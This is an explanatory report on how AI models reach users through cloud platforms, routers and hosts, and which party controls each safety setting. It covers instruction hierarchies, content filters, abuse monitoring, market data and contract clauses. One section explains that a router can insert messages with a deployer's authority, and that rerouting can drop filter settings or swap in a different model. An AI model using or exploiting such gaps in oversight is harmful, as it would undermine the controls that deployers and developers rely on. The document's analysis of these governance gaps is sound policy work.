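# Who controls the safety settings of AI models reached through intermediary platforms

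## The parties and the safety settings between a model and its user

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train large AI models and sell access to them. A hospital, bank or software firm that wants to build on one of these models can buy access directly, but many go through an intermediary. This may be a cloud provider that offers several firms' models under one contract, a service that forwards requests to hundreds of models, or a business that runs freely published models on its own machines. Any of these intermediaries, positioned between the model and the person who reads its answers, can affect the model's safety settings, which are the adjustable rules and mechanisms that limit what a model will do and who may use it, and determine how closely its use is monitored.

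### The parties

The *developer* is the company that trains a model. A *cloud platform* is a large computing provider's service that offers models from several developers; Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft Foundry and Google's Agent Platform (formerly Vertex AI) are examples. A *router*, such as OpenRouter, takes requests in one format and forwards each to one of many models. A *host* runs models on its own machines and answers requests to them. Hosts often run *open-weight* models, whose developers publish the parameters so that anyone can run or alter them. The *deployer* builds a model into a product or into its own work, and the *end user* is the person who uses that product. Cloud platforms, routers and hosts are all *intermediary platforms* because they give other organisations direct access to models.

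One company can hold several of these roles. Google, for example, trains models and runs a cloud platform that sells them alongside its competitors' models. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) maps the participants in the industry and finds that the large infrastructure companies often supply intermediary services as well. Its category of intermediary is wider than the one used here and includes firms that label data or monitor models for others.

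Researchers call the whole arrangement an *AI supply chain*. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a network of AI components and the organisations that provide them, which together produce an AI system. Its example is an app that transcribes and summarises doctors' visits. One organisation trains a language model, the app's maker adapts it, and two unrelated hospitals supply the data for the adaptation, so at least four organisations shape a single product. The paper represents the chain as a directed graph, where each component is a node with an arrow to whatever someone builds from it. A component's maker usually knows its "parents", the nodes one arrow back, but may know very little about anything further up.

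OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, 2026, require anyone who runs a "model-access intermediary platform", or another service that lets third parties directly access OpenAI's models, to first obtain the company's review and approval. Using a model to power an application's features does not by itself require that approval. OpenAI's *Business terms* also forbid customers from reselling or leasing access to their accounts.

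It makes practical sense to treat applications and intermediary platforms differently, because the maker of an application decides what the model is for, writes its instructions and limits what end users can do with it. Customers who buy access through an intermediary platform make those decisions themselves, and may then serve end users unknown to both the developer and the platform. OpenAI once vetted applications too. Its policy changelog shows that it dropped the requirement to register them in November 2022 and turned to automated and manual monitoring, so the 2026 rule brings back prior approval at a different point in the chain. Some products will be hard to classify. A chat service with an open text box and a menu of twenty models is an application in form, but its customers get something close to direct access, and OpenAI's wording does not make clear which it is.

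### Six kinds of safety setting

*Trained-in behaviour* consists of the refusals and habits that a model learned in training, which no platform setting can turn off. OpenAI publishes its intentions for this behaviour in its Model Spec, but the actual behaviour differs from them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives several reasons: training can lag behind the text, it can accidentally teach conflicting habits, and it cannot cover every situation that arises in real use. Even the developer therefore has imperfect control over this behaviour. With open-weight models, the developer also loses exclusive control, because anyone with the parameters can train the model further.

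A *system prompt* is a set of standing instructions that a developer, platform or deployer places before the user's message. Whoever writes it can change it within minutes at almost no cost. It is hard to inspect from outside. Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026) report in *Prompt Governance?* that most developers of large models keep their system prompts confidential, and that many models are instructed not to reveal them.

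A *content filter* is a classifier, separate from the model, that checks prompts or outputs and can block them. A deployer may therefore see two kinds of refusal that look much alike, one from the model and one from a filter. The model is no better able to tell them apart because, as OpenAI notes, it rarely has information about the safeguards around it. Cloud platforms let some customers adjust the thresholds that determine how strict a filter is.

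*Abuse monitoring* means logging and reviewing use to find violations, often across many requests. It can catch what a filter misses, such as a harmful project split into many harmless-looking questions, but only if some company keeps the questions long enough to compare them. Under *zero data retention*, which many business customers want for privacy, the company does not store prompts and outputs after answering the request.

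Under *verified access*, a developer loosens safeguards for customers whose identity and purpose it has approved. Cybersecurity is the typical case, since a defender looking for a flaw asks much the same questions as an attacker. An August 2026 entry in OpenAI's *Changelog* describes two such tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, for approved defenders working in explicitly authorised engagements.

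A *usage policy* is a developer's or platform's list of forbidden and conditional uses. Enforcement depends on monitoring and the threat of losing the account, because the policy itself blocks nothing. OpenAI may lift certain restrictions for specific partners case by case, and each exception covers only the approved partner, use and conditions. Platforms often pass on a developer's policy. For example, Databricks, a data and AI company, included a copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) in its own documentation. Such a copy can go out of date unless the platform updates it, and OpenAI has since rewritten the original.

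The table gives the normal position for each setting. Individual contracts depart from it.

| Setting | Who sets it | Who can loosen it | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained-in behaviour | Developer | Developer; for open-weight models, anyone able to retrain them | Anyone can read the published aims; only testing reveals the behaviour |
| System prompt | Developer, platform and deployer, each for its own | Whoever wrote it | Its writer, and any company that handles it on the way to the model; end users seldom |
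| Content filter | Whichever company runs it | That company, or its customer within the range on offer | The company that runs it; customers see the options and the blocked requests |
| Abuse monitoring | Whichever company receives and stores the requests | That company, usually by agreement with a customer | That company; others mostly learn of it from a warning or a suspension |
| Verified access | Developer, sometimes through a platform | Developer | Developer and approved customer |
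| Usage policy | Developer; platforms and deployers can add rules | Each author for its own rules | Everyone can read the text; exceptions may be known only to the parties |

### Which instructions prevail

Several parties can write instructions for the same model, so the model needs a rule for resolving conflicts between them. OpenAI's is the most detailed public rule. OpenAI calls the deployer, a customer who builds on its programming interface, the "developer". The deployer's standing instructions, which most people would call a system prompt, arrive in a "developer message". In OpenAI's terminology, a "system message" comes only from OpenAI.

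The October 2025 text of the Model Spec, published by OpenAI (2025), sets out these levels of authority, from highest to lowest:

1. *Root*: rules that nobody can override in a conversation. They come only from the Spec itself and are mostly prohibitions, for instance on helping with catastrophic or violent harm.
2. *System*: rules that OpenAI can vary through system messages, for example by product or by the user's age.
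3. *Developer*: the deployer's instructions.
4. *User*: the end user's instructions, and defaults that a user or deployer can override by asking explicitly.
5. *Guideline*: weaker defaults, such as those on tone, that give way to context alone. A user who asks for a realistic pirate has thereby waived the guideline against swearing.

Material with no authority, including quoted text, tool outputs and the model's own earlier messages, ranks below all of these. The model should first collect every instruction that might apply, then discard any that conflicts with the wording or evident intent of a higher-level one, has been replaced by a later message at the same level, or looks like a mistake. If two root rules conflict, it should default to doing nothing. Root and system rules had equal authority until September 2025, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.

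The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from October 29, 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI announced that it had reorganised the document around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, deployers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work subject to both. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) compared the new text with an earlier one and judged the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged". He also found that the principle that a model should control and communicate the side effects of its actions had moved from root to user level, where an explicit instruction can override it.

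Neumann and colleagues describe the same order in general terms as a "prompt stack", with the developer's baseline rules at the top, the deployer's instructions next, and the end user's lasting preferences at the bottom. If a deployer has told the model to avoid content about real public figures and a student asks for an essay on Taylor Swift, the model should refuse. The model's answer can reflect instructions from several organisations, none of which sees everything the others wrote.

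Cloud platforms and routers have no level of their own in either scheme, and the model does not check where a message came from. In OpenAI's design, the calling software labels each message with its role, and a customer may send any sequence of developer, user and assistant messages, including "assistant" messages that the model never wrote. A router could therefore add a sentence to a deployer's instructions, and that sentence would carry the deployer's full authority. If the router added it as a later message at the same level, it would override the deployer's wording wherever the two conflicted. The order of authority does not prevent this, though honest intermediaries may have no wish to do it.

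Models are trained to follow this order, but they do so imperfectly. Neumann and colleagues reviewed 287 research papers on system-level instructions and found contradictory claims about what such instructions can achieve. Some studies report fewer unsafe outputs when the prompt spells out values, while others report that models stay unsafe despite explicit safety directives. Neumann and colleagues warn policymakers that regulating the text of prompts may give a "false sense of control".

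### One request from a clinic

Suppose a clinic offers its patients a chatbot. The clinic buys access from a router, which sends the clinic's requests to a model on a cloud platform. A separate developer trained the model. A patient types that she missed her blood-pressure tablet this morning and asks whether she can take two tonight.

The clinic's software first puts the clinic's instructions ahead of her question. The model must explain what the leaflet says, never set a dose, and pass anything urgent to the nurse on call. The software may also fetch her list of medicines. Under the Model Spec, that list counts as information without authority, so the model should not treat a stray sentence in her file as a command. If the model is OpenAI's, the company's usage policy also applies. OpenAI forbids tools that give others tailored advice requiring a licence unless a licensed professional is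 appropriately involved, and the automation of high-stakes medical actions without human review. The clinic itself has to write instructions and staff night shifts to comply with those rules.

The request then reaches the router, which may have to convert it to the destination's format and can lose settings in the process. If that format has no separate place for the clinic's instructions, the router's software may put them in the patient's message, where they lose their higher authority. The format may also have no equivalent for an option that selects a stricter filter. When the first-choice destination is busy, the router may send the request elsewhere, perhaps to a model trained to refuse different requests. The router can also keep its own log, regardless of what the clinic has agreed with anyone else about storage.

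At the cloud platform, the account behind the request may well be the router's, so the platform's abuse monitoring would treat thousands of small customers as one large one. Any special permission the clinic holds may not apply here, since an exception granted to a named partner for a named use does not obviously extend to traffic under another company's account. The platform's content filter checks the question. A question about taking a double dose resembles one about self-harm, so a strict filter could block it before the model responds. The platform may also add its own instructions.

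The model receives the remaining text as a single block. Its answer depends on its training, the order of authority, and any message the developer has inserted. OpenAI acknowledges that customers may be unaware that such messages exist, and that the model has no way to detect whether there is an end user separate from the customer. *OpenAI Policies & Instructions*, a page from UCSF, the medical university in San Francisco, refers readers to the Model Spec as OpenAI's main publication on its system instructions. A hospital can study the Spec closely and still not know what a particular system message contained at a given time.

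The answer travels back through the same companies. The platform's filter may withhold it. The router may replace the specific reason for a block with a general error message. The clinic's software may shorten a long answer to fit a small chat window and cut off the warning at the end. The patient sees some advice, an apology or nothing, with no sign of which company was responsible.

In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh (2026) describe a similar hypothetical case in which a company provides a mental-health chatbot for its staff. An employee writes that he feels overwhelmed. A database adds his recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside service classifies the result as a crisis, and an open-weight model writes a therapeutic reply. His passing complaint becomes a formal report to his employer, although every component did roughly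 what its maker intended. Neumann and Singh argue that auditors will miss such failures if they test only the model or test each component separately. The example doesn't show how often this happens, but it does show why a developer's own safety tests cannot establish that the clinic's chatbot is safe.

Control over each setting along the patient's path depends on who can change it, who learns of the change, and who can reverse it. The graph model of Hopkins and colleagues defines the last two more exactly. A party that knows its chain only *m* steps back cannot see interactions further away; for a clinic that knows only its router, *m* is one. Control is "dispersed" when someone upstream can make a change that the party cannot undo by adjusting anything at its own step. The formal model covers only models and datasets, so applying it to filters and routers is an extension, but it fits the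 clinic's position well. If the cloud platform loosens its filter, the clinic can recover much of the protection by running its own filter, provided it learns of the change. If the platform tightens the filter so that questions about doses fail, the clinic cannot restore the answers by changing its instructions. It has to persuade the platform, probably through the router, or take its patients' questions to another supplier.

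## The market for access to models

How easily the clinic could switch providers depends on how it buys access. It can open an account with the developer, add the model to an account it already has with a cloud platform, or buy credit from a router. If it pays a host for an open-weight model, the developer may have no part in the sale.

A model often has the same list price through more than one route, so buyers tend to choose between routes on other grounds. When its models reached Amazon's cloud in June 2026, OpenAI said the main benefit was that customers could use them through the security, compliance, procurement and billing arrangements they already had. A hospital group whose lawyers and security staff have approved Amazon has much less left to approve when a new model appears there.

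### What each cloud platform carries

Microsoft was the only large cloud provider that could sell OpenAI's flagship models until the two companies ended its exclusive right on April 27, 2026. Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI could now serve all its products on any cloud, although they will ship first on Microsoft's cloud, Azure, unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support what they need. Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models until 2032.

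OpenAI still owes Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a total cap, but Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of what it earns by reselling OpenAI's products. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026), Microsoft gave up exclusivity in return for ending those payments. OpenAI therefore has a commercial reason to prefer customers who come to it directly or through another cloud. Index.vn reports that OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, had complained in an April memo that the Microsoft partnership limited OpenAI's reach among businesses.

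Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), put OpenAI's GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and coding agent Codex on general sale on Bedrock on June 1. In *GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, and Codex from OpenAI are now generally available* (2026), AWS promised the same prices that OpenAI charges directly. Some exclusivity remains. Index.vn reports that AWS is the only outside cloud company that may distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for large businesses.

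Anthropic had offered its models more widely from the start of the year. When it announced a $30 billion funding round, it called Claude the only frontier model on all three of the largest clouds. Claude Fable 5.1 arrived on Google's platform on September 1, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026). According to Google Cloud's documentation, a customer who picks a partner's model there still sends every request to Google's own addresses. Google therefore handles the traffic even when a competitor trained the model. The April agreement leaves OpenAI free to sell through Google as well.

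### How much revenue passes through the clouds

Anthropic's figures are the most detailed, because the company filed for a stock-market listing on October 26, 2026. Sales through cloud marketplaces brought in 11% of its revenue in 2023, 32% in 2024, 47% in 2025 and 48% in the first half of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. Total revenue in that half-year was $16.29 billion, so about $7.8 billion came through the marketplaces. By then, Anthropic's direct sales were growing nearly as fast as its marketplace sales.

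Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* reports that the cloud company bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. Anthropic still contracts directly with these customers, as Reuters reported in Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). At the end of 2025 customers owed Anthropic $909 million, and third parties were responsible for collecting 60% of it. A customer can thus have a contract with one company and be billed by another, which may know the customer better.

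Reuters calculated that Anthropic paid the platforms about $351 million in 2025 on $2.16 billion of sales, or about 16 cents per dollar. The rate may have risen sharply since. Fees to "channel partners", a group that includes the cloud companies, were $2.7 billion higher in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. If the cloud companies received all of that increase, they took about 35 cents of each dollar. Other partners presumably received some of it, so the true rate is probably lower, but it could be much lower and still exceed the 2025 rate.

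Anthropic's revenue is hard to compare with OpenAI's because the two companies account for some partner sales differently. If a customer pays $100 for Claude through a cloud provider, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor quoted in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026), said the choice depends on which company is the "principal" in the sale, meaning the one that controls the customer relationship and is responsible for delivering the product. Two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions. A person familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that OpenAI's method would lower Anthropic's revenue by about 6–10%. That estimate fits the 2025 fees, which were just under 8% of revenue, but it looks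 low for 2026, when the increase in partner fees alone equalled about 17% of half-year revenue.

The same difference explains why two figures for OpenAI's annualised revenue circulated in autumn 2026. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, put it at $50 billion and traced the earlier figure of $70 billion to an attempt to give investors a number comparable with Anthropic's. The gap is a shaky basis for estimating how much customers spend through partners, because a person familiar with the matter, cited in Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations*, attributes the higher number to gross revenue from partnerships with companies such as the chipmaker Nvidia, which is not one of the three big cloud platforms. If partners' cuts did make up the whole gap, customers were spending at least $20 billion a year on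 OpenAI's products through partners, or nearly 30% of the larger total. OpenAI submitted its listing papers confidentially, so the public has no breakdown like Anthropic's.

For accounting purposes, Anthropic treats itself as the principal, the party that controls the sale, because it sets the prices and delivers the service. A cloud platform can still run the content filter and keep the logs, so controlling the sale does not necessarily mean controlling the safety settings.

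### Shareholdings and computing contracts

The cloud companies that sell the models also own parts of the firms that train them. In its filing, Anthropic describes them as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors". The table lists the main ties. Bloomberg calculated the percentages, which Hindustan Times published. The last column shows the minimum Anthropic must spend on computing, whether or not it uses the capacity.

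| Cloud company | Leading models it sells | Stakes in developers | Anthropic's minimum spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude | Anthropic: roughly 9%, plus notes convertible into about 11% more. OpenAI: agreed to invest up to $50 billion | $110 billion through 2036 |
| Google | Its own Gemini, Anthropic's Claude | Anthropic: at least 6.6% | $114.5 billion through 2033 |
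| Microsoft | OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude | OpenAI: a major shareholder, with more than $13 billion invested since 2019. Anthropic: also an investor | $44.9 billion |

Amazon has put about $18 billion into Anthropic and may invest up to $15 billion more. Google has put in about $23 billion and committed another $20 billion, subject to performance targets. Financing agreements cap Amazon's stake at 12% and Google's at 14.99%, but each company can waive its own cap.

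Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic give them little formal power, so neither could simply vote for a looser filter or a stricter usage policy. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic says that one class of its shares has no vote except where the law requires it, and that "strategic business partners" are the main holders of that class. The company's co-founders will hold 50.1% of the general voting power through a single special share.

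The computing contracts probably give the cloud companies more influence. Anthropic trains and runs Claude on its partners' chips and in their data centres, and it concedes that moving the work elsewhere would be "costly, time-consuming". It also warns that the cloud companies can see its prices and commercial terms, and that they could give their own models better placement or sales incentives. OpenAI has tied itself to Amazon in a similar way. Index.vn reports that OpenAI expanded a $38 billion contract with AWS by $100 billion over eight years, in the same partnership that included Amazon's investment. A developer that disagrees with a cloud platform about safety is therefore disagreeing with a company that both supplies its computing and sells its models. None of this shows that a cloud company has used its position to change a safety setting.

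### Routers and independent hosts

Routers sell to a different kind of buyer. OpenRouter, which began in early 2023, calls itself the first and largest marketplace for models. In August 2026 it offered more than 400 models from over 80 providers (both developers and hosts). By November 10 it offered more than 600 models, according to *OpenRouter Reviews, Pricing & Alternatives* in the product directory Tools.us.org. Its providers include Amazon Bedrock and Anthropic, both already described here, so a customer can reach Claude through a router that may itself be buying from a cloud platform.

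OpenRouter passes on each provider's list price and earns its money from a fee on credit purchases. The fee is 5.5% on the standard plan and 8% on a business plan that can keep requests within the European Union or the United States. A free plan offers more than 25 free models, with a limit of 50 requests a day. Competitors put pressure on these fees. Vercel, a web-hosting company, advertises a similar service with no markup, and LiteLLM is open-source software that does much the same job.

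OpenRouter publishes weekly counts of the tokens it handles (fragments of text about the size of a short word). Isshiki (一色), who edits the Japanese technology publication Deep Insider, read about 4.9 trillion tokens off the chart for the week of September 8, 2025 and about 115 trillion for the week that ended on September 6, 2026, a 23-fold increase in a year. This is consistent with OpenRouter's own statements in August 2026, when it reported more than 10 trillion tokens a day, over 10 million developers and companies as users, and at least tenfold growth in every year since its founding.

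Chinese developers account for much of this. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (2026) estimates that their models rose from about 2% of OpenRouter's use in mid-2025 to more than half by June 2026. In the September week that Isshiki examined, eight of the ten most-used models were Chinese, and they processed about 59 trillion tokens, or 51% of the total. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna ranked second, behind a Tencent model whose traffic had nearly quintupled in a week. Two of the ten models, one from the Chinese firm MiniMax and one from Nvidia, were free. Together they accounted for between 7% and 8% of all tokens.

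Free offers can change the ranking within days. In late August, a free model called Ox Alpha reportedly reached first place with 17.5 trillion tokens in a week. Nobody had disclosed who developed it, so its users could not look up the developer's usage policy or safety tests.

Many of the Chinese models are open-weight, so several hosts can sell access to the same model and compete on price and speed. OpenRouter by default chooses among these hosts by price and availability. The developer may have no influence over such a sale beyond the licence it released with the weights.

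On August 19, 2026, the payments company Stripe announced an agreement to buy OpenRouter but did not disclose the price. SiliconANGLE's *Stripe buys AI model router OpenRouter in reported $7.5B deal* (2026) collected press reports of prices ranging from above $7 billion to above $8 billion. OpenRouter had been valued at $1.3 billion only a few months earlier, according to Semafor's *Stripe agrees to acquire OpenRouter for $8 billion* (2026). OpenRouter expected the sale to close within weeks and promised that its name, product and plans would stay the same and that no parent company would influence where it sends requests. CapitalG, the growth fund of Google's parent Alphabet, led OpenRouter's funding round in May, according to CNA's *Payments firm Stripe to buy marketplace OpenRouter in AI push*.

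The deal could matter for safety because Stripe already checks payments for fraud, and OpenRouter cited Stripe's skill with "fraud and abuse" as one reason for the sale. A company that sees both payments and request patterns could learn things about a customer that a model developer cannot learn from the router's bulk traffic. It is unclear whether Stripe will use the information this way.

### What OpenRouter's figures cover

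These rankings cover only traffic through OpenRouter, so they are not enough to conclude that Chinese models have taken over the market. They exclude all use of models that companies buy directly from developers or through their cloud accounts, or run on their own machines. People who use a router have chosen a service built for comparing and changing models, so they are more likely than a bank with a Microsoft contract to try a cheap new one.

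Token counts are also a poor measure of earnings or of the number of users. A program that calls a model all night can use more tokens than a large office of people typing, and Isshiki suspects such programs explain much of the growth. Sacra finds that OpenRouter's earnings per token fell by about 60% as customers moved to less expensive models.

Sacra puts OpenRouter's revenue at $140 million a year. If all of that came from a fee of about 5%, customers were spending roughly $2.8 billion a year through the router. Anthropic alone took in nearly three times that amount through the cloud platforms in six months. Rules that work only on cloud platforms would reach much of the spending but miss a very large number of requests.

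### What it costs to switch

A programmer using OpenRouter can switch models in a minute. OpenRouter accepts requests in the format that OpenAI's interface uses, so the customer usually needs to change only the model's name in the code. Forrester's *Stripe Is Acquiring OpenRouter To Control The AI Consumption Layer* makes the same point about large buyers, who would otherwise have to build a separate connection to each provider.

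Isshiki's program for translating the titles of research papers into Japanese shows how casually users can switch suppliers. It tries a free model on OpenRouter first, then the free allowance of Sakura Internet, a Japanese hosting company, and finally a paid model on OpenRouter. He had run it for about half a year without needing the paid model. The change in safety settings that may come with each new supplier hardly matters for the titles of published papers, but Isshiki advises more care with company documents.

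Large organisations find it harder to leave a cloud platform, partly because of how they buy computing. Many commit to spending a minimum amount with a cloud company in exchange for better terms, and AWS counts the use of OpenAI's models on Bedrock toward such commitments. Suppose a firm has committed to spending $10 million with Amazon this year, expects to spend only $9 million on other services, and needs $1 million worth of GPT-5.5. If it buys the model through Bedrock, it meets its commitment. If it buys directly from OpenAI at the same list price, it may still owe Amazon the remaining $1 million.

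Security approval is another expense. A hospital may need months to check where a supplier stores data and who can read it, and a router that chooses among dozens of hosts makes the review harder. The customer can limit which hosts the router uses, but then loses some of the savings and reliability that made the router attractive. Firms that use one model heavily and steadily may also save money by going directly to the developer, which avoids the router's fee.

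A deployer writes its system prompt by trial and error against a particular model, and wording that keeps one model from recommending doses may make another refuse to discuss tablets. The clinic could change the model's name in a minute, but it would then have to repeat its tests before letting patients use the new model. A common request format does not reduce that testing, and a deployer that skips it will not know what its safety settings now do.

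Customers can switch models easily, which limits what any single developer can achieve by being strict. If one model refuses a request, a router's customer can send it to another, and OpenAI's rule that intermediary platforms need its approval doesn't cover other companies' models. Easy switching also protects customers from a filter that blocks too much. A small software firm on a router can leave the same day, whereas a bank with a committed cloud budget and a year of tested prompts is more likely to ask its account manager for an exception.

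## Contract terms that pass a developer's rules to later customers

The bank's account manager can relax the cloud company's own rules, but some of the rules belong to the developer, which may have no contract with the bank. A contract normally binds only the parties who agreed to it, so a router's promise to follow OpenAI's usage policy does not by itself bind the router's customers. If the clinic from the earlier example broke that policy, OpenAI could cut off the router but would have no contract to enforce against the clinic.

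### How a developer reaches customers it did not sell to

One remedy is a *flow-down clause*, which requires a buyer to impose the same duties on its own customers. The April 2025 version of xAI's *Enterprise Customer Agreement* includes one. xAI, which develops the Grok models, has no contract with its customers' end users, so each customer must give them terms "at least as protective" of xAI as xAI's own. The customer is also responsible to xAI for every end user. If an order allows end users to build the service into their own products, the duties extend to the users of those products.

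Under a flow-down clause, each company can usually enforce only the promise its own customer made. If the clinic breaks the rules, the router can act against it but may not want to lose a paying customer. The developer can only put pressure on the router.

A *direct agreement* avoids that problem. The customer pays and connects through the platform but also accepts the developer's terms. On Bedrock, for example, AI21 Labs sells its own models, according to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, and anyone who uses one accepts the seller's terms. ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, quotes AWS's general rule that using a third-party model means agreeing to the terms that apply to it. The developer can then enforce its policy without the platform's help. But the agreement covers only the organisation that holds the AWS account, so the developer still needs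 a flow-down clause to cover anyone that organisation serves.

The last route is *third-party rights*. The supplier's contract with its customer gives the developer a right to enforce certain terms, although the developer never signed it. Google requires its resellers to grant it this right. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's own services agreement with customers, by contrast, excludes third-party beneficiaries, so only OpenAI and its customer can enforce it. For example, a patient harmed through a chatbot could not sue the chatbot's maker for breaking its promise to follow OpenAI's usage policy.

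| Route | To whom the later customer makes its promise | Who can enforce it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow-down clause | Its own supplier | The supplier | The supplier may prefer to keep the customer |
| Direct agreement | The developer | The developer | It stops at the organisation that accepted the terms |
| Third-party rights | Its own supplier, for the developer's benefit | The supplier and the developer | The supplier has to remember to include them |

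### OpenAI's approval rule

The rule fills a gap in older terms. In August 2023, OpenAI already forbade customers to resell or lease access to their accounts, and the 2025 agreement also bans trade in API keys, the codes that identify an account to OpenAI's servers. A router could have argued that it did neither, because it kept its account and keys and only forwarded other people's requests. That argument no longer works under the new wording. Authorised resale existed all along, since the 2025 agreement repeatedly mentions customers who pay through a reseller. OpenRouter sold OpenAI's models openly during these years, so it presumably had OpenAI's permission or tolerance.

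OpenAI vetted applications much more closely before November 2022, when it replaced app registration with monitoring. In its early years it judged customers' products by type, and in February 2021 it said that it did not allow tools for generating tweets or Instagram posts. By March 2022 it had a formal procedure called App Review, and until October 25 of that year customers had to wait for a decision after they submitted an application.

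Monitoring works best when each account corresponds to one product. If an application's account starts to produce fraudulent emails, OpenAI knows whose product to investigate. A router's account pools traffic from different products, so the account alone doesn't identify the source. There are also far fewer routers than applications, which makes it manageable to review them one at a time. These reasons probably justify the rule, but OpenAI has not given them itself.

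In the policy, OpenAI explains the neighbouring restrictions on training by saying that training another model on its outputs can transfer capabilities without the safeguards, but it does not explain the approval rule. Infobae (2026), the Argentine news site, reported that the rule covers model routers and AI gateways, and presented the update as a response to an extraction campaign that OpenAI had disclosed three weeks earlier. The timing makes that plausible, and some of the campaign's traffic did pass through other companies' services, but Infobae quotes nobody at OpenAI who connects the approval rule to the campaign. A commercial motive would fit the wording equally well, since the rule also lets OpenAI choose its resellers.

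The policy has no criteria for approval, no deadline for a decision and no list of approved platforms. When OpenAI considers exceptions to its other restrictions, it looks at the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments to comply. It may well ask routers about the same things. Amazon and Microsoft sell OpenAI's models under negotiated agreements and presumably got approval that way.

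Routers do not appear to have responded publicly. OpenRouter's *Terms of Service* (2026) date from August 31, before OpenAI announced the rule, and do not mention it.

Some routers may also have had until after November 20 to comply. Under the 2025 agreement, a change to OpenAI's policies does not affect an order that the customer and OpenAI had both signed before OpenAI gave notice of the change. For services launched after the signing, however, the new policy applies from the customer's first use. According to ConductAtlas (2026), a newer version of the agreement took effect on January 1, 2026. If that version kept these terms, a router with a signed order could have gone on selling older models under the old policy until renewal. The new policy would still have applied to each new model it added, and a router would probably struggle to attract customers without OpenAI's latest model.

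### Google's clause for resellers

Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum*, last changed on May 27, 2026, goes further than a flow-down clause. Customers must accept it separately for each project before they can access features that Google designates as "Advanced AI".

If the customer is a reseller that Google has appointed, its contracts with certain buyers must bind those buyers to duties equivalent to those in the addendum. The contracts must also give Google and its affiliates rights that they can enforce directly against the buyers. If a reseller supplied one of these models to the clinic, the clinic's contract would be with the reseller, but Google could enforce its own rights against the clinic even if the reseller did not want to act.

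The requirement applies to a "Non-TOS Customer", which the addendum does not define. The term seems to mean a buyer who has not accepted Google's own terms of service. A buyer who has accepted them already has a direct agreement with Google, so Google would not need third-party rights.

The addendum mainly gives Google permission to store prompts and outputs for up to sixty days and review them for violations, regardless of the customer's earlier choices. A reseller could hardly give that permission on behalf of a hospital that had never agreed to it, so under the clause the hospital gives it by signing the reseller's contract. The addendum adds no list of forbidden uses because those are already in Google's acceptable use policy and its separate policy for generative AI.

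The arrangement still depends on the reseller including the clause in its contract with the buyer. If the reseller leaves it out, Google has a claim against the reseller but not the buyer, and might not discover the omission until it wanted to use its right under the clause. It is also doubtful whether the clause covers a router that has opened an ordinary Google Cloud account, because the special terms are for partners that Google has appointed to resell. The addendum does not say explicitly whether a buyer that supplies the model to someone else must pass the terms on again, though "equivalent" duties might include this.

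### Claude on other companies' clouds

Anthropic adopted direct agreements with customers early, and its March 2024 terms for customers on Google's platform, then called Vertex AI, required them to follow its acceptable use policy and cooperate with reasonable requests for information. Anthropic received data on how much a customer used the service but not the content of the requests (Anthropic, 2024). A version of its Bedrock terms, republished by the software firm Contrast Security, also required customers to warn their own users that a model's factual statements may be false and need independent checking. The patient in the clinic's case who asked about her tablets should have seen such a warning.

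The 2024 terms were less strict than xAI's about end users, requiring customers only to use "reasonable efforts" to make sure that their users complied. A clinic that publishes the rules, investigates complaints and blocks offenders has probably met that requirement, even if one patient misuses the chatbot. Under xAI's agreement, the clinic would be responsible for that patient's misuse whatever precautions it had taken. Two contracts can therefore pass on the same list of forbidden uses but expose the intermediary to quite different risks.

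A direct agreement with the developer does not make the developer responsible for the platform. In an archived version of Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, customers on Bedrock and Vertex AI acknowledge that Anthropic is not responsible for either platform or for anything else they buy from Amazon or Google. If a cloud platform's filter lets something dangerous through, the customer has to raise it with the cloud company.

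Anthropic's commercial terms, as ConductAtlas quotes them, also forbid customers to resell its services "except as expressly approved by Anthropic". The same sentence forbids them to build competing products, which suggests that the purpose is at least partly commercial. In practice this is close to OpenAI's new rule, because a router needs the developer's consent under both. OpenAI's wording is more helpful to makers of ordinary applications because it makes clear that building a model into a product does not by itself require approval, whereas Anthropic's customers have to work out for themselves what counts as resale.

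### What OpenRouter's customers agree to

Under OpenRouter's terms, a customer accepts the terms attached to each model it uses and promises, in a flow-down clause, that its own customers will accept them too. The customer is solely responsible for any violation, including violations by its own customers. It must also cover OpenRouter's legal costs if its use of the service leads to a claim. OpenRouter limits its own liability to the amount the customer paid over the previous twelve months or $100, whichever is greater.

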